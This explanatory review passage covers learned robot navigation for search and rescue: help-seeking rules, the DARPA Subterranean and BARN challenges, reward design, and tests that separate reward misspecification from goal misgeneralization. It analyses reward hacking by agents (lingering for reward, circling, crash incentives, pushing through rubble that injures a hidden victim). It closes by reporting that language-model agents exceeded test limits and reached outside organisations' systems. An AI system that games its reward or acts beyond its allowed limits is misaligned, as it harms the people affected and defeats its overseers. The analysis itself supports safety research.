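Five of the rules relied on the agent's uncertainty about its next action. For example, the agent asked for help when its most probable action had a probability below a threshold, or when its probabilities were spread widely over the actions. The thresholds came from values that occurred in training. With each of the five rules, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it rarely asked, and the rules did not differ significantly from one another.

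But the agent mostly asked for help after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there. It rarely asked when it came to the coin in the middle of a level, because it was confident that it should keep moving right. Suppose the rescue robot asks for help whenever its most probable action has a probability below 0.8. At the side room, it assigns a probability of 0.97 to driving past, so it doesn't ask. At the empty end of the corridor, no action reaches 0.8, so it asks there, but it has already missed the victim.

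Trinh and colleagues therefore tried an observation detector called *Deep SVDD*. It trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point, and scores new inputs by their distance from that point. Applied to raw images, it worked only slightly better than the rules based on uncertainty, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It worked better on features the agent's network extracted from the image, but the agent still didn't ask for help more often when the coin appeared.

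An agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did significantly better than one that asked based on its uncertainty about actions, and about as well as the best version of Deep SVDD. The researchers suspect this is because random requests come throughout the level, so the expert can often correct the agent before it passes the coin. The comparison suggests that much of the benefit came from getting help early, and that the detectors were poor at recognising when the agent needed it.

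To see how much better a rule could be, they trained two more networks on the test levels to decide when to ask, which designers could not do for an obstacle they had not foreseen. Both networks did far better than the other rules, and better than the expert alone. The network given the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The network given the agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins were.

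These results indicate that the image contained the necessary information but the agent's features did not represent the coin. That fits the theory of policy confounding, in which a network can stop using information that its own routine has made redundant. The missing representation also limits what a designer can achieve by monitoring the agent's internal uncertainty, since the network cannot be uncertain about an object it does not represent. A separate detector that does not rely on the agent's features would avoid this problem, but the raw-image version of Deep SVDD shows that such a detector may still miss a small object.

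The expert in this experiment replaced one action at a time. A rescue robot told once to turn towards the side room might turn back on its next step, so Trinh and colleagues suggest studying longer periods of help. Their expert had also trained on the kind of level where the agent needed help, whereas a human operator may never have seen a similar collapse. *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses a related problem during training by having a teacher policy give advice only in situations similar to those it was trained on.

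### Handing over to a classical controller

A robot can also get help from a built-in controller instead of an expert. *Residual Reactive Navigation* (Rana, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) combined a learned policy with a classical controller that steers towards the goal and away from nearby obstacles. The policy learned a correction to add to the controller's speed and steering. Its reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose this sparse reward because they had found that the usual dense one led to long, inefficient routes.

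To estimate the policy's uncertainty, they ran its network 100 times with different connections switched off at random and measured how much the outputs varied. The more the outputs varied, the more likely the robot was to ignore the correction and follow the controller alone.

In new simulated environments, the robot reached its goal 93% of the time with switching and 87% without it. A policy that had learned the whole task without a controller also succeeded 87% of the time, and the controller alone succeeded 80% of the time. These rates match 14, 13 and 12 successes out of 15, so the differences may come from only one or two trials.

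The researchers then tested a real robot on two routes through an office, counting any collision as a failure. The second route included a long, narrow corridor unlike anything in training. The robot failed there without switching but completed the route in 223 seconds with it. The controller alone took 422 seconds. A standard navigation program took 191 seconds but failed on the first route, which the robot completed with switching.

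This is good evidence that switching can get a robot through an unfamiliar corridor, though from very few trials. It is weaker evidence that switching would help in a blocked one. A separate planner gave the robot a new target every three metres, so the controller never had to find a long detour by itself. Controllers of this type can get stuck where the pull of the goal and the push of the obstacles cancel out, which could easily happen at the rubble. The robot would then have switched to a controller with the same weakness.

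### When no one can answer and waiting is unsafe

The main objection to stopping and asking is that a rescue robot may have no radio link and no safe place to wait. The accident replays show that standing still is not always safe. Stopping the arm in time could have prevented 124 of the 130 accidents with boxes or spheres that started at rest, but only 27 of the 68 with a box that was already moving. A robot under an unstable ceiling may be closer to the case of the moving box.

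One reply is to choose a fallback that suits the danger. The robot could back out the way it came, which was clear a moment ago, instead of stopping under the ceiling. If it has lost its radio link, it could return to the last place where the link worked. Suppose it meets the rubble at t = 10, takes ten steps to return to the entrance and waits five more for an answer. It then needs 50 steps to reach the victim by the detour, because it first has to drive back up part of the corridor. It arrives at t = 75, for a return of 0.47, compared with 0.55 if it had taken the detour straight away.

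If the operator's directions always work and a failed attempt earns 0, asking gives a higher expected return unless the robot has at least an 86% chance of finding the detour alone. Designers could build this comparison into the robot, but they would need a realistic estimate of its chance of success in a situation it has never met. The calculation also leaves out the operator's time and the risk of driving through the damaged building twice.

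Safeguards can also run on board the robot, as they did in the switching robot, which needed no radio link to hand over control. *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* (2025) presents a *shield*, a program that blocks unsafe actions. As the robot runs, the shield infers hidden properties such as friction and the softness of the ground, and adjusts to them. In simulations, it significantly reduced safety violations, including under conditions outside the training range, and added little computing time. Such a shield might keep the rescue robot from tipping over on loose debris, but the robot would still need a planner or a person to find another way to the victim.

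## Evidence from physical robots and search and rescue

Some of the most detailed field evidence on search robots comes from the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that ended in 2021. The winning team used reinforcement learning to train its robots to walk, but planning programs and a human supervisor chose their routes. During the final run, passages closed on two of the team's four walking robots, and one of them stayed stuck until the end. This is better evidence about how planners cope with new obstacles than about how learned policies do.

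### Learned walking and planned routes

*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) is the winning team's own account. It cites a 2009 survey by Robin Murphy and colleagues, which concluded that robots needed navigation and mapping abilities developed specifically for underground work. The challenge's final was held in Kentucky, on a course that combined tunnels, urban rooms and caves. Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including backpacks, fire extinguishers and mannequins that stood in for survivors. A team earned one point for each object it identified correctly and located to within five metres. CERBERUS scored 23 points and won on a tie-break.

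The team's main robots were four ANYmals, which walk on four legs. A learned policy controlled their steps. The team had trained it in simulation on randomly generated terrain, varying the robot's mass and the ground's friction. They had also added errors to its terrain map so that it learned to keep walking when the map was unreliable. An exploration planner chose which unexplored area to visit next, and a navigation planner searched for a safe path there. The supervisor assigned each robot an area and a time limit, and decided which of its finds to report.

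The learned walking was reliable, and none of the four robots fell in the final. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) reports that an earlier learned controller drove two robots through four 60-minute missions in the 2020 round without failing. According to *CERBERUS* (2022), the team's older controller, which relied on a hand-built model, was more prone to failure because the robots had trouble perceiving the ground. *Perceptive Locomotion with Controllable Pace and Natural Gait Transitions Over Uneven Terrains* (2023) attributes many falls at the final to robots trotting at nearly the same frequency at different speeds, but gives no count. These are competition records, so they don't isolate the effect of learning.

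The learned controller failed in a preliminary run when a robot caught its foot in a railway track. The robot kept trying to walk forward until its motors drew too much current and it shut down. This resembles the rescue robot pushing at rubble, although a planner had chosen the walking robot's direction.

Another team, CSIRO Data61, used deep reinforcement learning to drive tracked robots through narrow gaps. Both teams used learning to handle difficult ground and other programs to choose the destination.

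### Routes that closed during the mission

Before the final run, the organisers added obstacles that the teams did not know about. One closed an opening after a robot had stepped in, and another dropped an object from the ceiling when a robot came near.

ANYmal 1 was following a planned route to a new area when one of these obstacles blocked its path. It kept trying for a while, until a monitoring program triggered a command to retrace its route. The obstacle prevented that too. Only the supervisor could cancel that command, but the robot was out of radio range and he did not realise that the robot was still working. ANYmal 4 got stuck in a similar way while returning to the start. It was still in range, so the supervisor cancelled the command and sent it to explore elsewhere.

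Backing out along a route that was clear a moment ago can therefore fail, even though it seems a sensible fallback. A robot needs a way to abandon its fallback, and in this case only a person could provide one.

The results for the four robots show how little a score can reveal about such a failure.

| Robot | Time in the course | Distance | Objects scored | Share of time in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
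| ANYmal 1 | 57 min | 240 m | 8 | 31% |
| ANYmal 2 | 60 min | 687 m | 8 | 69% |
| ANYmal 3 | 47 min | 311 m | 1 | 34% |
| ANYmal 4 | 50 min | 500 m | 6 | 58% |

ANYmal 1 scored as many objects as any other robot, although it ended the run trapped.

Other delays came from the way the programs worked together. Two traffic cones left a gap too narrow for ANYmal 4. The navigation planner correctly kept the robot out but did not pass this information to the exploration planner, which continued to propose the same gap.

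ANYmal 2 got caught on a scaffolding pole for about 20 seconds. Its planner had switched between passing the pole on the right and on the left, and because of a delay of up to half a second, each new plan started from a position the robot had already left. Once the robot was very close to the pole, its sensors could no longer detect it. The pole disappeared from the map, and the planner drew paths straight through it until the robot drifted free.

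*ArtPlanner* (Wellhausen and Hutter, 2023) reports 90 minutes of autonomous operation across the four robots with no planning or locomotion failures. The trapped robots don't contradict this, because the claim concerns the navigation planner, and those robots got trapped when other parts of the system directed them along routes that had closed. In a preliminary run, the exploration planner proposed a path over the edge of a subway platform, and the navigation planner's safety margin kept the robot from going over.

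A planner, like a learned policy, can repeat a useless action if nobody has written a rule for the situation. But engineers can trace the cause, such as a missing message between two programs, and fix it without retraining a network.

### Learned driving through narrow courses

The BARN Challenge (Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation) measures learned navigation on physical robots more directly. Each team programs the same small wheeled robot to drive through a dense field of obstacles to a known goal. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2024 competition, where a learned policy that turned sensor readings directly into driving commands won the physical round for the first time. Classical programs had won in 2022 and 2023.

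The winning team, LiCS-KI, trained a network to imitate the classical program that had won the year before, rather than using reinforcement learning. During the demonstrations, the team added random noise to the driving commands, so the training data also included examples of how to continue from positions slightly off the usual path. This noise is similar to the random actions that helped some agents cope with the icy maze.

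In simulation, a run scored 0 if the robot hit anything or failed to arrive. Otherwise, the score was the shortest possible travel time at top speed divided by the actual time, up to a maximum of 0.5. LiCS-KI averaged 0.4762 over ten runs in each of 50 unseen layouts. Since no run could score more than 0.5, at least 95% of its runs must have succeeded.

On the physical courses, which the organisers built from cardboard boxes, each team had five attempts per course.

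| Team | Simulation score | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiCS-KI | 0.476 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| AIMS | 0.472 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| EIT-NUS | 0.380 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| MLDA_EEE | 0.248 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Only the best three attempts per course counted, so LiCS-KI's official result was six successes out of nine. Its policy was perfect on two courses and failed every time on the hardest one, which AIMS completed three times with a classical method.

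Xiao and colleagues see little sign of a gap between simulation and reality, since the same team won both rounds. The other results fit that view less well, because EIT-NUS beat MLDA_EEE in simulation but never finished a physical course. The physical courses also had sharper turns and less clearance than the previous year's, so the lower success rates may be due to their difficulty as much as to the change from simulation to reality.

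The winning robot used a conventional planner to supply the route and a learned policy to drive towards the next point on it. On the physical courses, the team added a program that checked each movement for collisions and could make the robot slow down, turn on the spot or back up. All the teams combined several components, and most wrote reversing behaviours for when the robot got stuck. Xiao and colleagues conclude that no single method can yet handle every arrangement of obstacles.

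The teams also had 20 minutes to adjust their robots to each course before the timed attempts, so the results do not measure how a robot copes with a course it has not seen before. For 2025, the organisers planned to add moving obstacles and "cold trials", in which robots would attempt a course before any adjustment. Nine teams entered the 2025 simulation round and four attended the physical one, according to the 2025 edition of *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*.

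### Rewards for searching

Unlike the BARN robots, which had the location of their goal, a search robot has to find the victims, so its designers must decide what to reward while it searches. They might base the reward on victims found, area explored or time taken, but each choice gives the robot some way to earn reward without helping anyone.

Even a reward for each victim found depends on what counts as finding one. In the Subterranean Challenge, a survivor was worth one point, the same as a backpack, so training a policy on that score would not favour looking for people first. Duplicate reports are another problem. CERBERUS had set its carbon dioxide detector to trigger at half the concentration that the organisers specified, and ANYmal 4 sent 30 gas reports in five minutes, apparently because it kept updating its estimate of where one leak was. The supervisor had to review them and scored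 no points between the 15th and 33rd minutes. A policy rewarded for each report could have learned to stay near the leak. DARPA discouraged false reports by limiting each team to 45 reports.

Miranda, Neto and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation by Reward Shaping*, rewarded exploration to keep robots from getting stuck in dead ends. Their robot knew the direction and distance of its target but had no map of the obstacles. It received 100 for arriving and lost 200 for a collision or for running out of time. At every other step, its reward was

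r = G/d + l + v − |ω|

Here G is the area it has newly mapped, d is its distance from the target, l is the shortest laser reading straight ahead, v is its forward speed and ω is its turning speed.

This could help the rescue robot at the rubble. Pushing against the rubble reveals no new area, so G is 0, and l is small because the rubble is directly ahead. If the robot turns round, l rises, and it earns more reward when it enters an unmapped room. Miranda and colleagues report that their reward, combined with a suitable learning algorithm, outperformed three earlier rewards at avoiding dead ends and collisions. One of those three rewarded only arrival and penalised only collisions.

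The same formula also rewards lingering. If the laser readings are in metres, a robot standing two metres from a wall receives a reward of 2 per step. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, standing there until time runs out after 500 steps yields a discounted total of about 197 after the penalty, compared with 100 for arriving immediately. The robots did travel to their targets, so either training did not find this solution or the program rescaled the readings. In a real search, a reward for newly mapped area also gives a robot no incentive to re-examine a room it mapped through smoke.

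Speed is another possible proxy for exploration. In tests by Sivashangaran and colleagues, one policy covered only 8% of the test area, driving in circles in one part of it. Its reward encouraged throttle, which a vehicle can keep using while circling, although the reward also penalised excessive steering. Their better policy, trained on a racetrack, later avoided obstacles in a laboratory and a forest, after a change to the reward stopped the zigzagging seen in earlier real-world tests. They give no success rates for these trials.

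When a reward penalises every time step, crashing early can score better than reaching the goal late. *Adaptive and Explainable Deployment of Navigation Skills via Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2023) describes a high-level policy trained to decide how cautiously a robot should drive. The policy received 0 on reaching the goal and −1 at every other step, and collisions also ended the episode. Without discounting, a crash after 10 steps would therefore score about −10, while reaching the goal after 60 steps would score about −60.

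The robots did not learn to crash on purpose. In a simulated corridor with moving obstacles, the high-level policy drove slowly and carefully, probably in part because it could only choose among driving skills trained with other rewards, most of which penalised collisions or closeness to obstacles. Another possible reason is that the program treated a crash differently from an arrival. The maze robot described earlier could receive the same penalty per step, but it could not end the episode by breaking itself.

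### Wrong destinations in the field

With 18 minutes left in the final, the CERBERUS team launched a small drone to explore the upper part of a cave. The drone flew competently but to the wrong place. It began to explore the space above the staging area, and a safety pilot had to land it.

The fault was in the drone's objective, as it is in reward misspecification, though the behavior superficially resembles goal misgeneralization. The planner's objective was to explore unmapped space, which it had not learned from training, and the team could not mark the staging area as off limits in three dimensions.

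None of these accounts of the Subterranean Challenge describes a case of goal misgeneralization. This is unsurprising, because the policy trained by reinforcement learning controlled walking and did not determine where the robots went. The navigation policies of Miranda and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues did head for a destination, but they received its position as an input. Designers can vary that position throughout training, which makes it harder for a policy to learn to head for a fixed place.

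A policy that had to infer where victims might be would have more opportunity to learn a proxy, such as going to the ends of corridors. The argument that a rescue robot could do this is based on simulated mazes and games, not on findings from rescue work. These accounts are not strong evidence against it, either. CERBERUS missed 17 of the 40 objects, and a record of breakdowns and blocked routes would not show whether its robots tended to overlook a certain kind of place.

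### Harm that the objective leaves out

Field evidence is better for objectives that omit a kind of damage. CERBERUS compared possible paths using a network trained on simulated walks to predict how long a movement would take and how likely it was to fail. A movement counted as a failure if the robot did not reach its target, but not if it merely bumped into something on the way.

Wellhausen and Hutter tested several planners on data recorded during the final. When a planner relied on this network alone, 25.4% of its paths touched an obstacle. For their own planner, which combined the network with a geometric collision check, the figure was 6.3%. Most of these paths only grazed the obstacles, but the researchers warn that even slight bumps can damage a robot's equipment or get the robot stuck. These figures describe planned paths, not actual collisions, but they show how a network can learn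 its task well and still treat damage as acceptable because it counted as acceptable in the training data.

The rescue robot could do the same at the rubble, with worse consequences. Suppose it reaches the rubble at t = 10 and pushes through to the victim. As at the damaged wall, this earns a reward of 0.74, compared with 0.55 for the detour. But a second victim is sheltering in a hollow under the rubble, and the hollow collapses when the robot pushes through. The log would still record a fast, successful mission because the reward counts only arrival.

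At least three explanations fit this log:

- The robot has no useful response to rubble. It kept driving forward as it would in a clear corridor, and the rubble happened to give way. This is a capability failure, even though the robot reached the victim.
- The robot is heading for the end of the corridor, where the victim happened to be. This is goal misgeneralization.
- The robot is looking for victims and has learned that pushing through debris is quicker than going round. This is reward misspecification.

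The last explanation applies only if the robot practised with debris in training or compares routes during the mission. Otherwise, how little reward it loses by pushing cannot have influenced its choice. The explanations can also overlap, because the reward omits injuries regardless of what the robot has learned.

### Telling the explanations apart

Engineers can separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time in a simulation and running the same policy again.

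| Change | No useful response to rubble | Seeks the corridor's end | Seeks victims by the quickest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the victim to a side room before the rubble | Goes to the side room, unless the sight of the rubble disrupts it | Drives past and forces its way through | Goes to the side room |
| Move the victim and clear the rubble | Goes to the side room | Drives to the empty end | Goes to the side room |
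| Leave the victim and the rubble in place, but open a detour that is quicker than pushing | Pushes at the rubble | Takes the detour | Takes the detour |

Moving the victim to the side room can show that a robot has learned the wrong goal. Clearing the rubble as well rules it out as the reason the robot missed the room. If the robot still drives past, engineers should also check that it can recognise a person there. Clearing the rubble but leaving the victim at the end of the corridor would not distinguish the three robots, because all of them would drive straight there.

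The quicker detour tests whether the robot compares routes or just keeps driving. If the robot takes the detour and also finds the victim in the side room, the most likely explanation for the harm is that the reward included no penalty for it.

Engineers could test that explanation directly by adding a penalty for disturbing rubble and retraining the robot. Retraining also gives the robot practice with rubble, so they should train a second copy in the same buildings for the same time without the penalty. If only the copy trained with the penalty takes the long detour, practice alone does not explain the change. If neither copy takes it, the robot may still lack the skill, or the penalty may be too small.

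In this example, the robot disturbs the rubble at t = 10, so a penalty of c reduces its return by 0.99¹⁰c, or about 0.90c. The detour becomes the better choice when c is above about 0.21. If there is no detour, pushing through is still worthwhile as long as c is below about 0.82. The penalty should therefore be between these values, so that the robot pushes through only when there is no detour.

But disturbing rubble is only a proxy for hurting someone. In simulation, the designers know where the second victim is and could penalise the injury itself, for example by 1. The robot would then have to estimate the probability that someone is under the rubble, and the detour would be better whenever it was above 21%. Designers who consider an injury caused by the robot worse than a failed rescue would choose a larger penalty.

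Adding the penalty can also hide the fact that a robot has learned the wrong goal. A robot that seeks corridor ends would learn to take the detour, find the victim at the end and appear to be fixed. Engineers therefore need to move the victim again after retraining to check what the robot is seeking.

OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 that language-model agents had gone beyond the limits of tests and reached the systems of outside organisations. These agents are only partly like the rescue robot, because they can be told their limits in words, while the robot has only its reward. In both cases, though, a record of what happened can fit more than one explanation.
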